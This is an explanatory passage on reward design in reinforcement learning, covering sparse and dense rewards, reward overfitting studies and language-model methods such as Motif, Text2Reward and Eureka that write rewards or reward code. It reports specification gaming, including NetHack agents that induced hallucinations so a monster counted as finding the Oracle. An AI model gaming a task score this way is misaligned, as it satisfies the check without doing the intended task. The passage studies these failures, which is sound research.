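# Language models that write reward functions and progress estimators for reinforcement learning

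## Rewards, policies and the problem of sparse feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. The rule that calculates the rewards is called the reward function. People have mostly written reward functions themselves, drafting one, training an agent on it, and revising it when the agent does something unwanted. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models to write reward functions as code. In some later methods, the model writes only a function that estimates progress on the task, and a fixed procedure converts those estimates into rewards.

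Much reinforcement learning research does not face this problem because it uses benchmarks that come with a reward function. Roy (2024) argues in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in real applications, the choice of reward becomes a major factor in whether a project succeeds.

### One task: turning a cup

In the Swing Cup task, two robot hands in a physics simulator must grasp a cup by its two handles and turn it to a target angle. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task as part of Bi-DexHands, a benchmark of 20 simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands.

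The *state* describes the simulated world at one instant. For Swing Cup it is 428 numbers: 398 for the hands, such as the positions, speeds and forces of the joints, and 30 for the cup, its handles and the target. An *action* is a list of 52 numbers, 26 for each hand, of which 20 drive the joints and six shift and rotate the base of the hand. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network that picks an action 30 times per simulated second. One action and its result make up one *environment step*.

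After each step t the agent receives a reward r_t. The *discounted return* adds these rewards up and gives later ones less weight:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.96 for nearly all their tasks, so a reward that arrives 30 steps (one simulated second) later counts for 0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29 of its original value. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

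Most papers on automated reward design train their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, estimates whether each action led to a better return than expected, and makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. It also clips its objective, so that moving an action's probability more than a set fraction from its old value in one update brings no further gain.

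### Why a reward for success alone gives so little to learn from

In Swing Cup, an attempt succeeds if the cup is within 0.785 radians (about 45 degrees) of the target orientation. The most direct reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward* because most attempts give no signal.

An untrained policy acts more or less at random. Suppose that random behaviour succeeds once in a million attempts and that an attempt lasts 100 steps. Chen and colleagues train each policy for 100 million steps, which would allow a million attempts. The expected number of successes is then one, and the chance of seeing none is

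$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

In more than a third of such runs, the agent would never receive a reward. Every return would be zero, so PPO would have no basis for favouring any action and the policy would not improve. The remaining runs would do little better, because a single success makes all the actions shortly before it more probable, whether useful or accidental, and the agent may need another million attempts to distinguish them. If random behaviour succeeded once in a hundred attempts, the same budget would yield 10,000 successes even without any learning.

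The figure of one in a million is only an illustration, but the difficulty also occurs in practice. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett et al., 2024) compared several kinds of reward on all 20 Bi-DexHands tasks and found that effective policies were difficult to train with sparse rewards on most of them.

### Dense rewards and their weights

A *dense reward* pays something at every step, so that the agent can tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one long before it succeeds. The reward that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand for Swing Cup has three varying terms:

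$$r = -d_{\text{left}} - d_{\text{right}} + \frac{5}{|d_{\text{target}}| + 0.1} - 1$$

The first two are the distances from each hand to its handle, and d_target is the remaining angle between the cup and its target. Moving a hand towards its handle now increases the reward, even if the cup has not yet moved.

The terms measure different things in different units, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose two hands start 0.2 metres from their handles and the cup is half a turn from its target. Closing both gaps raises the reward by 0.4 per step. Turning the cup to the edge of the success region raises the third term from about 1.5 to about 5.6, a gain of 4.1. If the designer had written 0.05 in place of 5, the same turn would gain only 0.04, a tenth of the gain from reaching the handles. A policy that held the cup still would then lose very little reward, so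 the formula might train a useless policy even though it describes the same task.

Weighted sums of this kind remain the normal form of reward code. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic compared methods that generate such code with language models, and they describe most of the resulting functions as weighted sums. They also set out the trade-off behind the choice of reward. A sparse reward can state the goal accurately and still be too hard to learn from, while a dense one is easier to learn from but can pull the agent towards something other than the goal. (One family of added rewards, potential-based shaping, avoids that pull in theory.)

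### The reward design problem

A dense reward is a means to an end, and a good one need not resemble the end very closely. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this precise by separating two functions that reinforcement learning had usually treated as one. The reward function drives the agent's learning. The *fitness function*, or task score, measures how well the agent does by the designer's own standard. The designer then looks for the reward that leads to the highest score:

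$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of reward functions under consideration, A is the training procedure, A(R) is the policy it produces from R, and F is the task score. The expectation averages over chance, since two training runs on the same reward can end differently. For Swing Cup, F is the share of attempts in which the cup ends within 45 degrees of its target. Singh and colleagues applied F to the agent's whole lifetime, including the time it spent learning. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the definition to rewards written as code and applies F to the trained policy.

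A policy trained on a different reward can score higher on the task than one trained on the task score itself. This can happen because training has a limited number of steps and explores imperfectly, and a different reward can make up for some of this. If training always found the best policy for its reward, no other reward could do better than the task score.

Singh and colleagues showed the effect in a small grid world of 36 squares. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one penalized the agent 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 for being hungry alone, which amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, a state the fitness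 function ignores. Fitness peaked at that penalty, and only penalties close to it beat the best reward function that ignored thirst. Some reward functions favored avoiding thirst so strongly that the agent did not eat often enough. Even in this small world, the weights mattered as much as the choice of what to reward.

Scoring a candidate R takes a lot of computation because F takes a policy as its input, and the designer must first train that policy on R. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe this as a search for good policies nested within a search for good reward. Each step of the outer search requires a complete inner search. Bi-DexHands runs at more than 30,000 environment steps per second on a single graphics card, with 2,048 copies of the task in parallel. At 30,000 steps per second, a run of 100 million steps takes just under an hour, and fifty candidates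 trained one after another take about two days.

Reading a reward function's code is a poor substitute for training a policy on it. In one round of a search that the Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers report, a language model wrote eight rewards for a task in which a robot arm presses a button. All eight passed the preliminary checks. After a million steps of PPO on each, the best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. A single run is also a noisy measurement, because it gives one draw of F(A(R)), while the definition uses the average. Ma and colleagues accept that noise during their search, where they train one policy per candidate, and they train five only for the final reward.

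### Bi-DexHands and its success tests

Much of the evidence on automated reward design comes from Bi-DexHands. Its hands are simulated copies of the Shadow Hand, a commercial robot hand the size and shape of a man's. Chen and colleagues matched the tasks to skills that children acquire at different ages, from pushing a block to catching a ball. Each task has a hand-written dense reward. Ma and colleagues list a success test for each task and use it as the task score. The table gives six examples, with distances in metres.

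| Task | Success test | Age for a similar human skill |
|---|---|---|
| Push Block | Both blocks within 0.1 of their goals; half a point if only the left one is | 5–6 months |
| Swing Cup | Cup within 0.785 radians (45°) of the target orientation | 11 months |
| Lift Underarm | Pot within 0.05 of the target position | 12 months |
| Re-Orientation | Rotation error below 0.1 radians (about 6°) | 18 months |
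| Pour Water | Kettle spout within 0.05 of the bucket | 48 months |
| Two Catch Underarm | Distances of two thrown objects from their goals add up to less than 0.06 | Adult |

The tests don't cover everything the tasks require. In Swing Cup, the hands are supposed to hold the cup and turn it together, but the test checks only the angle, so a policy would also pass if a stray finger knocked the cup round to the target angle. Such gaps allow specification gaming, in which a policy scores highly without doing what the designer intended.

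Bi-DexHands suits research on language models because its hand-written rewards provide a human baseline. It was also released after the September 2021 training cutoff of GPT-4, the model Eureka uses, so Ma and colleagues thought GPT-4 was unlikely to know much about its tasks. That argument is weaker for newer models, which may have trained on the published rewards. The benchmark is still used, and the experiments in *R^2E* (2026), a framework for automated reward design, include several of its tasks. A newer benchmark, *BiDex-100* (2026), offers more than 100 two-handed tasks and gives partial credit for completed subtasks.

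### Automated reward search before language models

The simplest way to search for a reward is to test every candidate. Besides the 3,240 rewards in the world of food and water, Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 in a second grid world, where the agent had to open a box and eat the food inside before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. Although the search had no built-in preference for practice, the best reward it found penalised hunger less while a box was opening, so the agent practised opening empty boxes and was ready when food appeared.

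Singh, Lewis and colleagues later described these experiments more fully in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* and noted that they had not tried to search efficiently. An inefficient search was feasible because an agent's whole life in the box world lasted at most 20,000 steps. Scoring 54,000 rewards on Swing Cup, at just under an hour each, would take one graphics card more than five years.

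Evolutionary methods try fewer candidates and focus on variations of the successful ones. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) used genetic programming, which treats each candidate as a small program, scores a population of them, and builds the next generation by altering and recombining the better ones. This kind of search can change the form of a reward function as well as its numbers. But it makes changes without any information about what a cup or a handle is, so it can reject a senseless change only after a training run.

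In 2019, Chiang and colleagues and Faust and colleagues also applied evolutionary search to rewards, as part of work known as AutoRL (automated reinforcement learning). According to Ma and colleagues, these early methods were built for particular tasks and adjusted only the parameters inside a reward template that a person had supplied. For Swing Cup, such a search could find that the turning term needs a weight of 5, but a person would first have to think of measuring the distance to the handles.

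## Designing rewards by hand

Researchers in reinforcement learning have designed rewards by trial and error for decades, but they began to study the consequences only recently.

### How common trial and error is

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from company research divisions and US universities who had designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had used trial and error to refine their latest reward function, and 15 had started from someone else's. To judge a draft, 18 had watched the agent after training and 15 had plotted some measure of performance. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because it had exploited a loophole.

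The survey was small and its respondents were volunteers, but research on self-driving cars shows the same pattern. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They learned directly from the researchers how the rewards in eight of these papers were designed, and all eight came from trial and error. The researchers had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

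Many of the resulting rewards had serious flaws. At least 13 of the 19 papers used *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help, on top of rewards for the outcome. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes. Such rules of thumb can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

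Knox and colleagues also used each reward to compare a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher total. For example, a reward that gives 1 point per metre and deducts 100 for a collision would give 400 points to a car that crashes after 500 metres and none to a car that stays parked.

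The other two rewards ranked these drives correctly but were still very tolerant of crashes. The strictest of the nine would favour driving over staying parked even for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.)

Knox and colleagues accept that a large crash penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move, which is a reason a designer might give for using a small one. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

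Trial and error does remove some faults. The reward functions in the driving papers had no blatantly catastrophic loopholes, perhaps because their designers had noticed the resulting behaviour and adjusted the reward. Knox and colleagues consider the method appropriate for tuning a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate from the true one. They also accept it when the designer learns something from an agent's behaviour about what the task should reward. They object to changing the definition of the task merely because one algorithm has difficulty learning it.

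### Rewards that suit only one training setting

A designer who works by trial and error normally tests every draft with the same algorithm and much the same settings. The winning draft may therefore be a good reward in general, or it may only suit those settings. Booth and colleagues call the latter case *reward function overfitting*. Let D₁ be the training settings on which the designer tested the rewards, and D the wider range of settings in which someone might use them. A setting consists of an algorithm, its parameters and the environment. A reward R₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward R₂ for which

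$$\mathbb{E}_{A \sim D_1}\big[F(A(R_1))\big] > \mathbb{E}_{A \sim D_1}\big[F(A(R_2))\big] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{A \sim D}\big[F(A(R_1))\big] < \mathbb{E}_{A \sim D}\big[F(A(R_2))\big]$$

As before, F is the task score and A(R) is the policy produced by training on R, here in the setting A. Training on R₁ gives a higher task score where the designer tested it, but a lower score on average elsewhere.

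To find out how common this is, Booth and colleagues used a version of Hungry Thirsty, the world of food and water from Singh and colleagues' experiments. As before, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and the task score counts the steps without hunger. In this version, the food and water are in randomly chosen corners, walls block some moves, and an episode lasts 200 steps. At each step, the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10% on each later step.

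A reward function in this world is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

- a is the reward for being hungry and thirsty
- b is the reward for being hungry but not thirsty
- c is the reward for being thirsty but not hungry
- d is the reward for being neither.

The sparse reward that copies the task score is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196.

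The researchers trained ten agents on each reward function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. They added up the task score over all 2,000 training episodes, so a reward function did well only if agents learned from it quickly. They repeated the experiment with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at 0.99 but only 11% at 0.8.

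Booth and colleagues found that how rewards ranked under one discount factor or learning rate was a poor guide to how they ranked under another. They measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at 0.99 has about a 53 or 54% chance of also beating it at 0.8. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the algorithm's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11.

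Some of this disagreement must be noise, since ten agents give only a rough average. Booth and colleagues therefore trained 1,000 more agents on each of the rewards whose results differed most between settings, and the large differences remained. The table gives the ranges they calculated for the average number of steps without hunger, out of 400,000 training steps.

| Reward [a, b, c, d] | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.8 | Discount factor 0.5 |
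|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] | 4,965–20,234 | 86,653–101,922 | Not reported |
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 91,486–106,754 | 73,935–89,204 | 2,312–17,580 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 90,442–105,710 | 99,649–114,917 | 93,017–108,286 |

The reward in the top row does well at a discount factor of 0.8 but nearly fails at 0.99, while the one below it does well at 0.99 but nearly fails at 0.5. Overfitting is not inevitable, because the reward in the bottom row works at all three discount factors. But even this reward depended on the learning rate, and its range fell to 46,150–61,419 when Booth and colleagues raised the rate from 0.05 to 0.25.

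Rewards also transferred poorly between algorithms. The researchers took 107 rewards written by human experts, all of which described the task correctly at least in its easier layouts, and used them to train agents with Q-learning and three methods based on neural networks: PPO, DDQN and A2C. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the correlation between the rewards' results was between −0.08 and 0.13. For PPO and A2C it was 0.25, and the sparse reward was the best of the 107 for both. Agents trained with the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] averaged 232,055 steps without hunger under DDQN but only 107 steps under A2C.

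These results affect how researchers compare algorithms. If a team tunes a reward using PPO and then uses it to compare PPO with another algorithm, the comparison favours PPO. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as an algorithm setting that the team may tune to speed up learning.

### What thirty experts wrote

The 107 rewards came from a study in which Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could in about an hour. Each participant chose the four reward numbers, an algorithm and its settings. They could watch the agent, see graphs of its progress and try again as often as time allowed. The designers of the ten best agents would get a $10 bonus. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

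To check whether a submitted reward described the task correctly, the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for it and compared that policy's task score with that of the corresponding policy for the sparse reward. They did not use the participant's trained agent because it might have failed for other reasons. They repeated the check with the food and water in different positions. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% of participants had submitted rewards that would produce the wrong behaviour in some layouts even with a perfect learning algorithm.

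The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so some participants may have seen few of the difficult layouts. Designers of real systems face a similar problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who tests a robot only on grass and dirt paths, so the reward includes nothing about lava. The paper treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind, and argues that an agent should be cautious about applying it elsewhere.

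Many participants also overfitted. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts. They retrained agents on all the rewards these people had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, agents trained with DDQN went 138,092 steps without hunger on a rejected reward and 1,031 on the submitted one.

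The 68% figure depends on a lenient test. A participant counts as overfitting if the gap reaches 20,000 steps with just one of the three algorithms, and that gap is only four steps per 200-step episode. Booth and colleagues also report a stricter count, which averages each reward's results over the three algorithms and finds that 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfitted. Sometimes the rejected reward was very similar to the submitted one. Participant P28 tried [−1, −0.1, 0, 1], which averaged 35,367 steps without hunger, but submitted [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1], which averaged 8,793.

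Almost all the participants (97%) shaped their rewards, for example by giving the agent reward for not being thirsty. This was unnecessary, because every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. Half of the participants identified a specific fault at least once before changing a reward. At other times participants chose numbers with little reason, and P28 called one "some arbitrary small value".

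All of this evidence comes from one toy world where the researchers knew the true task score. The participants were all students, seven of them undergraduates, except for one postdoctoral researcher. They had an hour, while a real project might allow weeks. A more experienced team would probably make fewer mistakes with four numbers. But real rewards have more terms, and the driving papers show that published researchers also make basic errors in their rewards.

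### Why ranking states by goodness can go wrong

Many of the incorrect rewards had the same cause. Most participants (83%) set the four numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state. Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being only hungry was better than being only thirsty, and being both was worst, and so chose the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. According to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this never eats, so its task score is zero.

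The rules of the world are simple enough to show why with arithmetic. This example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. It ignores discounting and places the food nine steps from the water, which is the greatest distance on the smaller grid, the grid P25 used.

An agent that stays at the water and drinks on every step is always hungry and never thirsty. It earns 0.3 per step.

The intended behaviour is a cycle. The agent leaves the water, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, and walks back to drink. Thirst arrives with a probability of 10% per step, so the agent eats ten times on average, and the tenth meal leaves it thirsty. If it never becomes thirsty on the way to the food, a typical cycle looks like this:

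| Part of the cycle | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the water and on the way to the food: hungry, not thirsty | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Eating: neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| After the last meal: thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back to the water: hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Whole cycle | 29 | | 2.65 |

The average is 2.65 / 29 ≈ 0.09 per step, less than a third of what the agent earns by drinking. The walk back cancels everything it earned from the nine best steps.

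Most attempts go worse than this, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. In the other 61% of attempts, the agent has to turn back before it has eaten anything. Including those failed trips, the cycle averages a reward of about −0.08 per step, against 0.3 for drinking. Yet the cycle has the higher task score, since it leaves the agent free of hunger on about 23% of steps.

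Reducing the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.3 to 0 would not solve the problem. Drinking would then average 0 per step, but the cycle would average about −0.20, because the agent would still be penalized for every thirsty step on the way back. The original rewards barely work at a distance of three steps. The cycle then averages about 0.32 per step, slightly more than drinking, so a designer who tested only that layout could reasonably conclude that the reward was correct.

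P25's ranking is a sensible judgement of the agent's prospects, since an agent that is only hungry can go and eat, while a thirsty one has to find water first. But the learning algorithm already accounts for prospects when it adds up future rewards. Rewarding the agent for being in a promising state gives it an incentive to stay there.

Only 30% of participants commented on how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit each state. One of them, P23, pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to stay at the water. P23 still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives a reward of 0.5 for that state and fails when the food and water are in opposite corners.

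Errors of this kind are also hard to spot by reading the numbers. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose the better reward function from each of several pairs for the same world. 55% of the participants did no better than chance when they had only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of some example behaviour.

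### The costs that automation can and cannot remove

Designing a reward by hand takes the designer's time and, as Roy points out, requires another training run for every revision. The designer also risks writing a reward that describes the wrong task. Spending more time on the reward does not necessarily reduce that risk, because further revisions may only fit it more closely to one algorithm or one layout.

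Automation mainly saves the designer's time. In Eureka, for example, a language model writes and revises the reward code. Testing the candidates still requires training policies on them, and there may be more candidates than a person would have tried. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents a system that writes and evaluates rewards from a text description of the task. In the paper's experiments, the average candidate failed, and finding a good one took several runs.

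An automated search can catch some wrong specifications if it judges policies by a separate task score, but it may still miss others. P25's reward would score zero if the search trained and tested a policy with the food nine steps away, but the search might keep the reward if every test used the three-step layout. The task score can also have gaps, as the Swing Cup test does, because a person usually has to write it too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* makes the point that a higher benchmark score does not by itself show that a policy does what its designer intended.

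Reward search may make overfitting worse. A search normally trains every candidate with the same algorithm and settings, then keeps the one with the highest score. Booth and colleagues' participants overfitted after trying about four rewards each. A search that tries dozens has more chances to find a reward that works only under the conditions in which it was tested.

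## Language models that write reward code

Researchers have used language models to supply rewards in three ways. The model can judge what an agent has done and output a reward value, fill in the weights and targets of a formula that people have written, or write the whole reward function as code. Examples of all three appeared in 2023. The methods differ in what people must provide and how often the language model has to run.

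### Judging behaviour directly

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 in place of a reward function. After an episode, a program builds a prompt from a description of the task, the user's aim, a text account of what the agent did, and a question asking whether the behaviour met the aim. The user can state the aim or show it through examples. A second program converts GPT-3's answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

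One of their tests was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. The researchers trained agents to reject the offers that a particular user would reject, such as anything below 30% of the money, without stating that threshold in the prompt. One example with a short explanation was enough for GPT-3 to label new offers accurately. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32% on average.

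This approach suits aims that are hard to express as a formula, such as negotiating in a "versatile" style, but it requires another answer from the model for every new episode. Even for this small game, Kwon and colleagues could make only a limited number of queries, so they collected GPT-3's answers to 50 proposed splits in one batch and reused them as rewards.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, moved the language model's work to before training. They used NetHack, a dungeon game that shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Motif has three stages:

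1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compares 500,000 pairs of messages and picks the one that suggests better play, or neither.
2. A small neural network learns to give each message m a score r(m), so that the preferred message in a pair tends to score higher.
3. The agent trains with PPO on a reward calculated from these scores, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

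The reward for a message also depends on N(m), the number of times it has appeared in the episode:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \begin{cases} r(m)\,/\,N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold ε removes low scores, which may only reflect noise in Llama 2's answers. Dividing by the count stops the agent from seeking the same message over and over. With β = 1, for example, the reward for a message would be a tenth as large on its tenth appearance as on its first.

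Agents trained only on this reward reached higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. They also made progress on two tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained only on a reward for success never succeeded at these tasks.

The results on the hardest task, finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon, need more caution. Agents trained with Motif combined with the task's own reward succeeded in about 30% of attempts, but they almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a yellow mold, eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations, and wait near a monster until it looked like the Oracle, which the game counted as success. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agents learned to go down and find the real Oracle.

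Motif also needs a varied collection of recorded play. The researchers got theirs from agents trained on the game score for a billion steps, so they already had a reward that worked. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for recorded play by labelling messages while the agent trained. The best version of this method matched Motif on three of four tasks.

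In their experiments, a large language model was too slow to label every step. The game ran at about 30,000 steps per second, and a run of 2 billion steps took 19 to 20 hours. In that time, a smaller Llama model on its own graphics card labelled about 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. At that rate, labelling every step would have taken more than five years.

### Filling in a template

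Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, asked GPT-4 for numbers instead of judgements. People first write a set of simple reward terms, and the total reward always has the same form:

$$R(s, a) = -\sum_{i} w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big)$$

Each r_i measures the gap between the robot's current state and a target ψ_i. The function n_i turns the gap into a penalty, which is lowest when the gap is zero, and w_i is the penalty's weight. If the robot should raise its body, for example, r_i could be the body's current height minus the desired height. The language model sets the weights and targets.

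GPT-4 writes reward code in two stages. It first describes the motion in English by filling in a template with blanks for choices and numbers. Given a second prompt, it then translates that description into function calls that set the weights and targets. The first stage matters for tasks with several steps. When the researchers left it out and asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often rewarded opening the drawer but not moving the hand towards the handle.

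Yu and colleagues gave these rewards to a planner instead of training a policy on them. The planner simulates many short sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. The user therefore sees the result almost at once and can correct it. In one demonstration, four instructions were enough to get a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks, nine on a four-legged robot and eight on a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. Their system solved 90% of them, while an alternative in which GPT-4 called a fixed set of robot skills solved 50%. But their system needs someone to write a new motion template for each type of robot, and GPT-4 cannot add a reward term that nobody has supplied. They also note that their rewards cannot change during a task.

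### Writing the whole function

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes a complete reward function without relying on fixed terms. It receives an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", a description of the robot and objects written as Python classes, and a list of useful functions. If the code crashes, the system sends the error message back to GPT-4 to fix, which reduced the share of faulty code from 10% to nearly zero.

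Free-form code can do things that a fixed sum of terms cannot, such as measure the distance to a whole surface, which helps with an object like a chair that a single point describes poorly. It can also use conditions to reward the agent for approaching a cube, then for grasping it, and only then for lifting it. GPT-4 was more likely to write such stages clearly after seeing one expert reward for a similar task. Without an example, it tended to add all the stages together, and the resulting policies usually did worse.

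The generated rewards roughly matched or beat the reference rewards in success rate and learning speed on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the reference rewards, so the comparison did not favour GPT-4. They also generated rewards for six new movements, such as a backflip, then watched the videos themselves and judged 94% to 100% of attempts successful.

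One of the better results on a door-opening task came from a generated reward that omitted the last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. This made the task easier to learn, and the policy met the success test in a slightly different way from the one the reference reward encouraged.

A person can also watch a video of the trained policy and comment on it. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first draft was fairly good, but helped less when the draft was poor. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, using only the videos and learning curves.

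Reward code takes little compute to run because it is an ordinary program that does not call the language model. The number of queries to the model therefore depends on the number of drafts, not the number of environment steps. Eureka prompts the model for code that can be compiled and run on a graphics card, which lets one call to the code calculate the rewards for thousands of copies of a task at once.

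| Method | Output of the language model | What people supply | When the language model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Whether an episode met the aim | The aim, plus programs that turn episodes into text and answers into numbers | Once per new episode |
| Motif | Which of two messages suggests better play | Text messages about events and a varied set of recorded play | 500,000 comparisons before training |
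| Language to Rewards | Weights and targets | Reward terms and a motion template for each type of robot | Two stages per instruction |
| Text2Reward | Reward code | An instruction and a description of the environment in Python | Once per draft, plus repairs |
| Eureka | Reward code | A task description, environment source code and a task score | 80 drafts per search |

### How Eureka searches for a reward

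Text2Reward relies on a person to say what is wrong with a draft. Eureka replaces that person with a task score and an automatic report on training. Each search has five rounds, and every round has the same steps:

1. **Build the prompt.** A script extracts the part of the environment's source code that computes the agent's observations. This gives GPT-4 the names of the available variables but not the reference reward. The prompt adds a description of the task and some general advice, such as returning each component of the reward separately. It contains no template and no example from another task.
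2. **Write 16 candidates.** GPT-4 writes them independently, so a mistake in one need not affect the others. If half of all candidates crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash is 1 in 65,536.
3. **Train one policy on each working candidate.** Every policy trains with PPO and the same settings. The task score then ranks the candidates.
4. **Report on the best one.** The report lists the value of each reward component at regular points during training, with its maximum, mean and minimum. It gives the same figures for the task score and the length of the episodes.
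5. **Ask for revisions.** GPT-4 receives the best candidate's code and report, and writes 16 new versions.

The prompt also includes instructions for interpreting the report. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes during training, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove it. If one component is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should rescale it to a suitable range.

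In pseudocode, the search looks like this:

```
start_prompt = task description + observation code + advice
prompt = start_prompt
best_reward = none
best_score = minus infinity

repeat 5 times:
    candidates = 16 reward functions written by GPT-4 from prompt
    for each candidate that runs:
        train one policy on it with PPO
        record its reward components during training
        measure the policy's task score

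    winner = candidate with the highest task score in this round
    if winner's score > best_score:
        best_reward = winner
        best_score = winner's score

    prompt = start_prompt + winner's code + report on winner

return best_reward
```

Each round revises the previous round's winner, even if an earlier round produced a better reward, but the search returns the best candidate from any round. GPT-4's prompt stays short because it includes only the latest winner and its report. Ma and colleagues restarted the search five times for each task.

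### One revision of a real reward

For one of their tasks, making a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible, Ma and colleagues published the full exchange between two rounds. The winner of the second round rewarded speed and an upright posture. This table shows four of the ten readings in its report:

| Measure | 1st reading | 4th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity reward | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
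| Posture reward | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Task score | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
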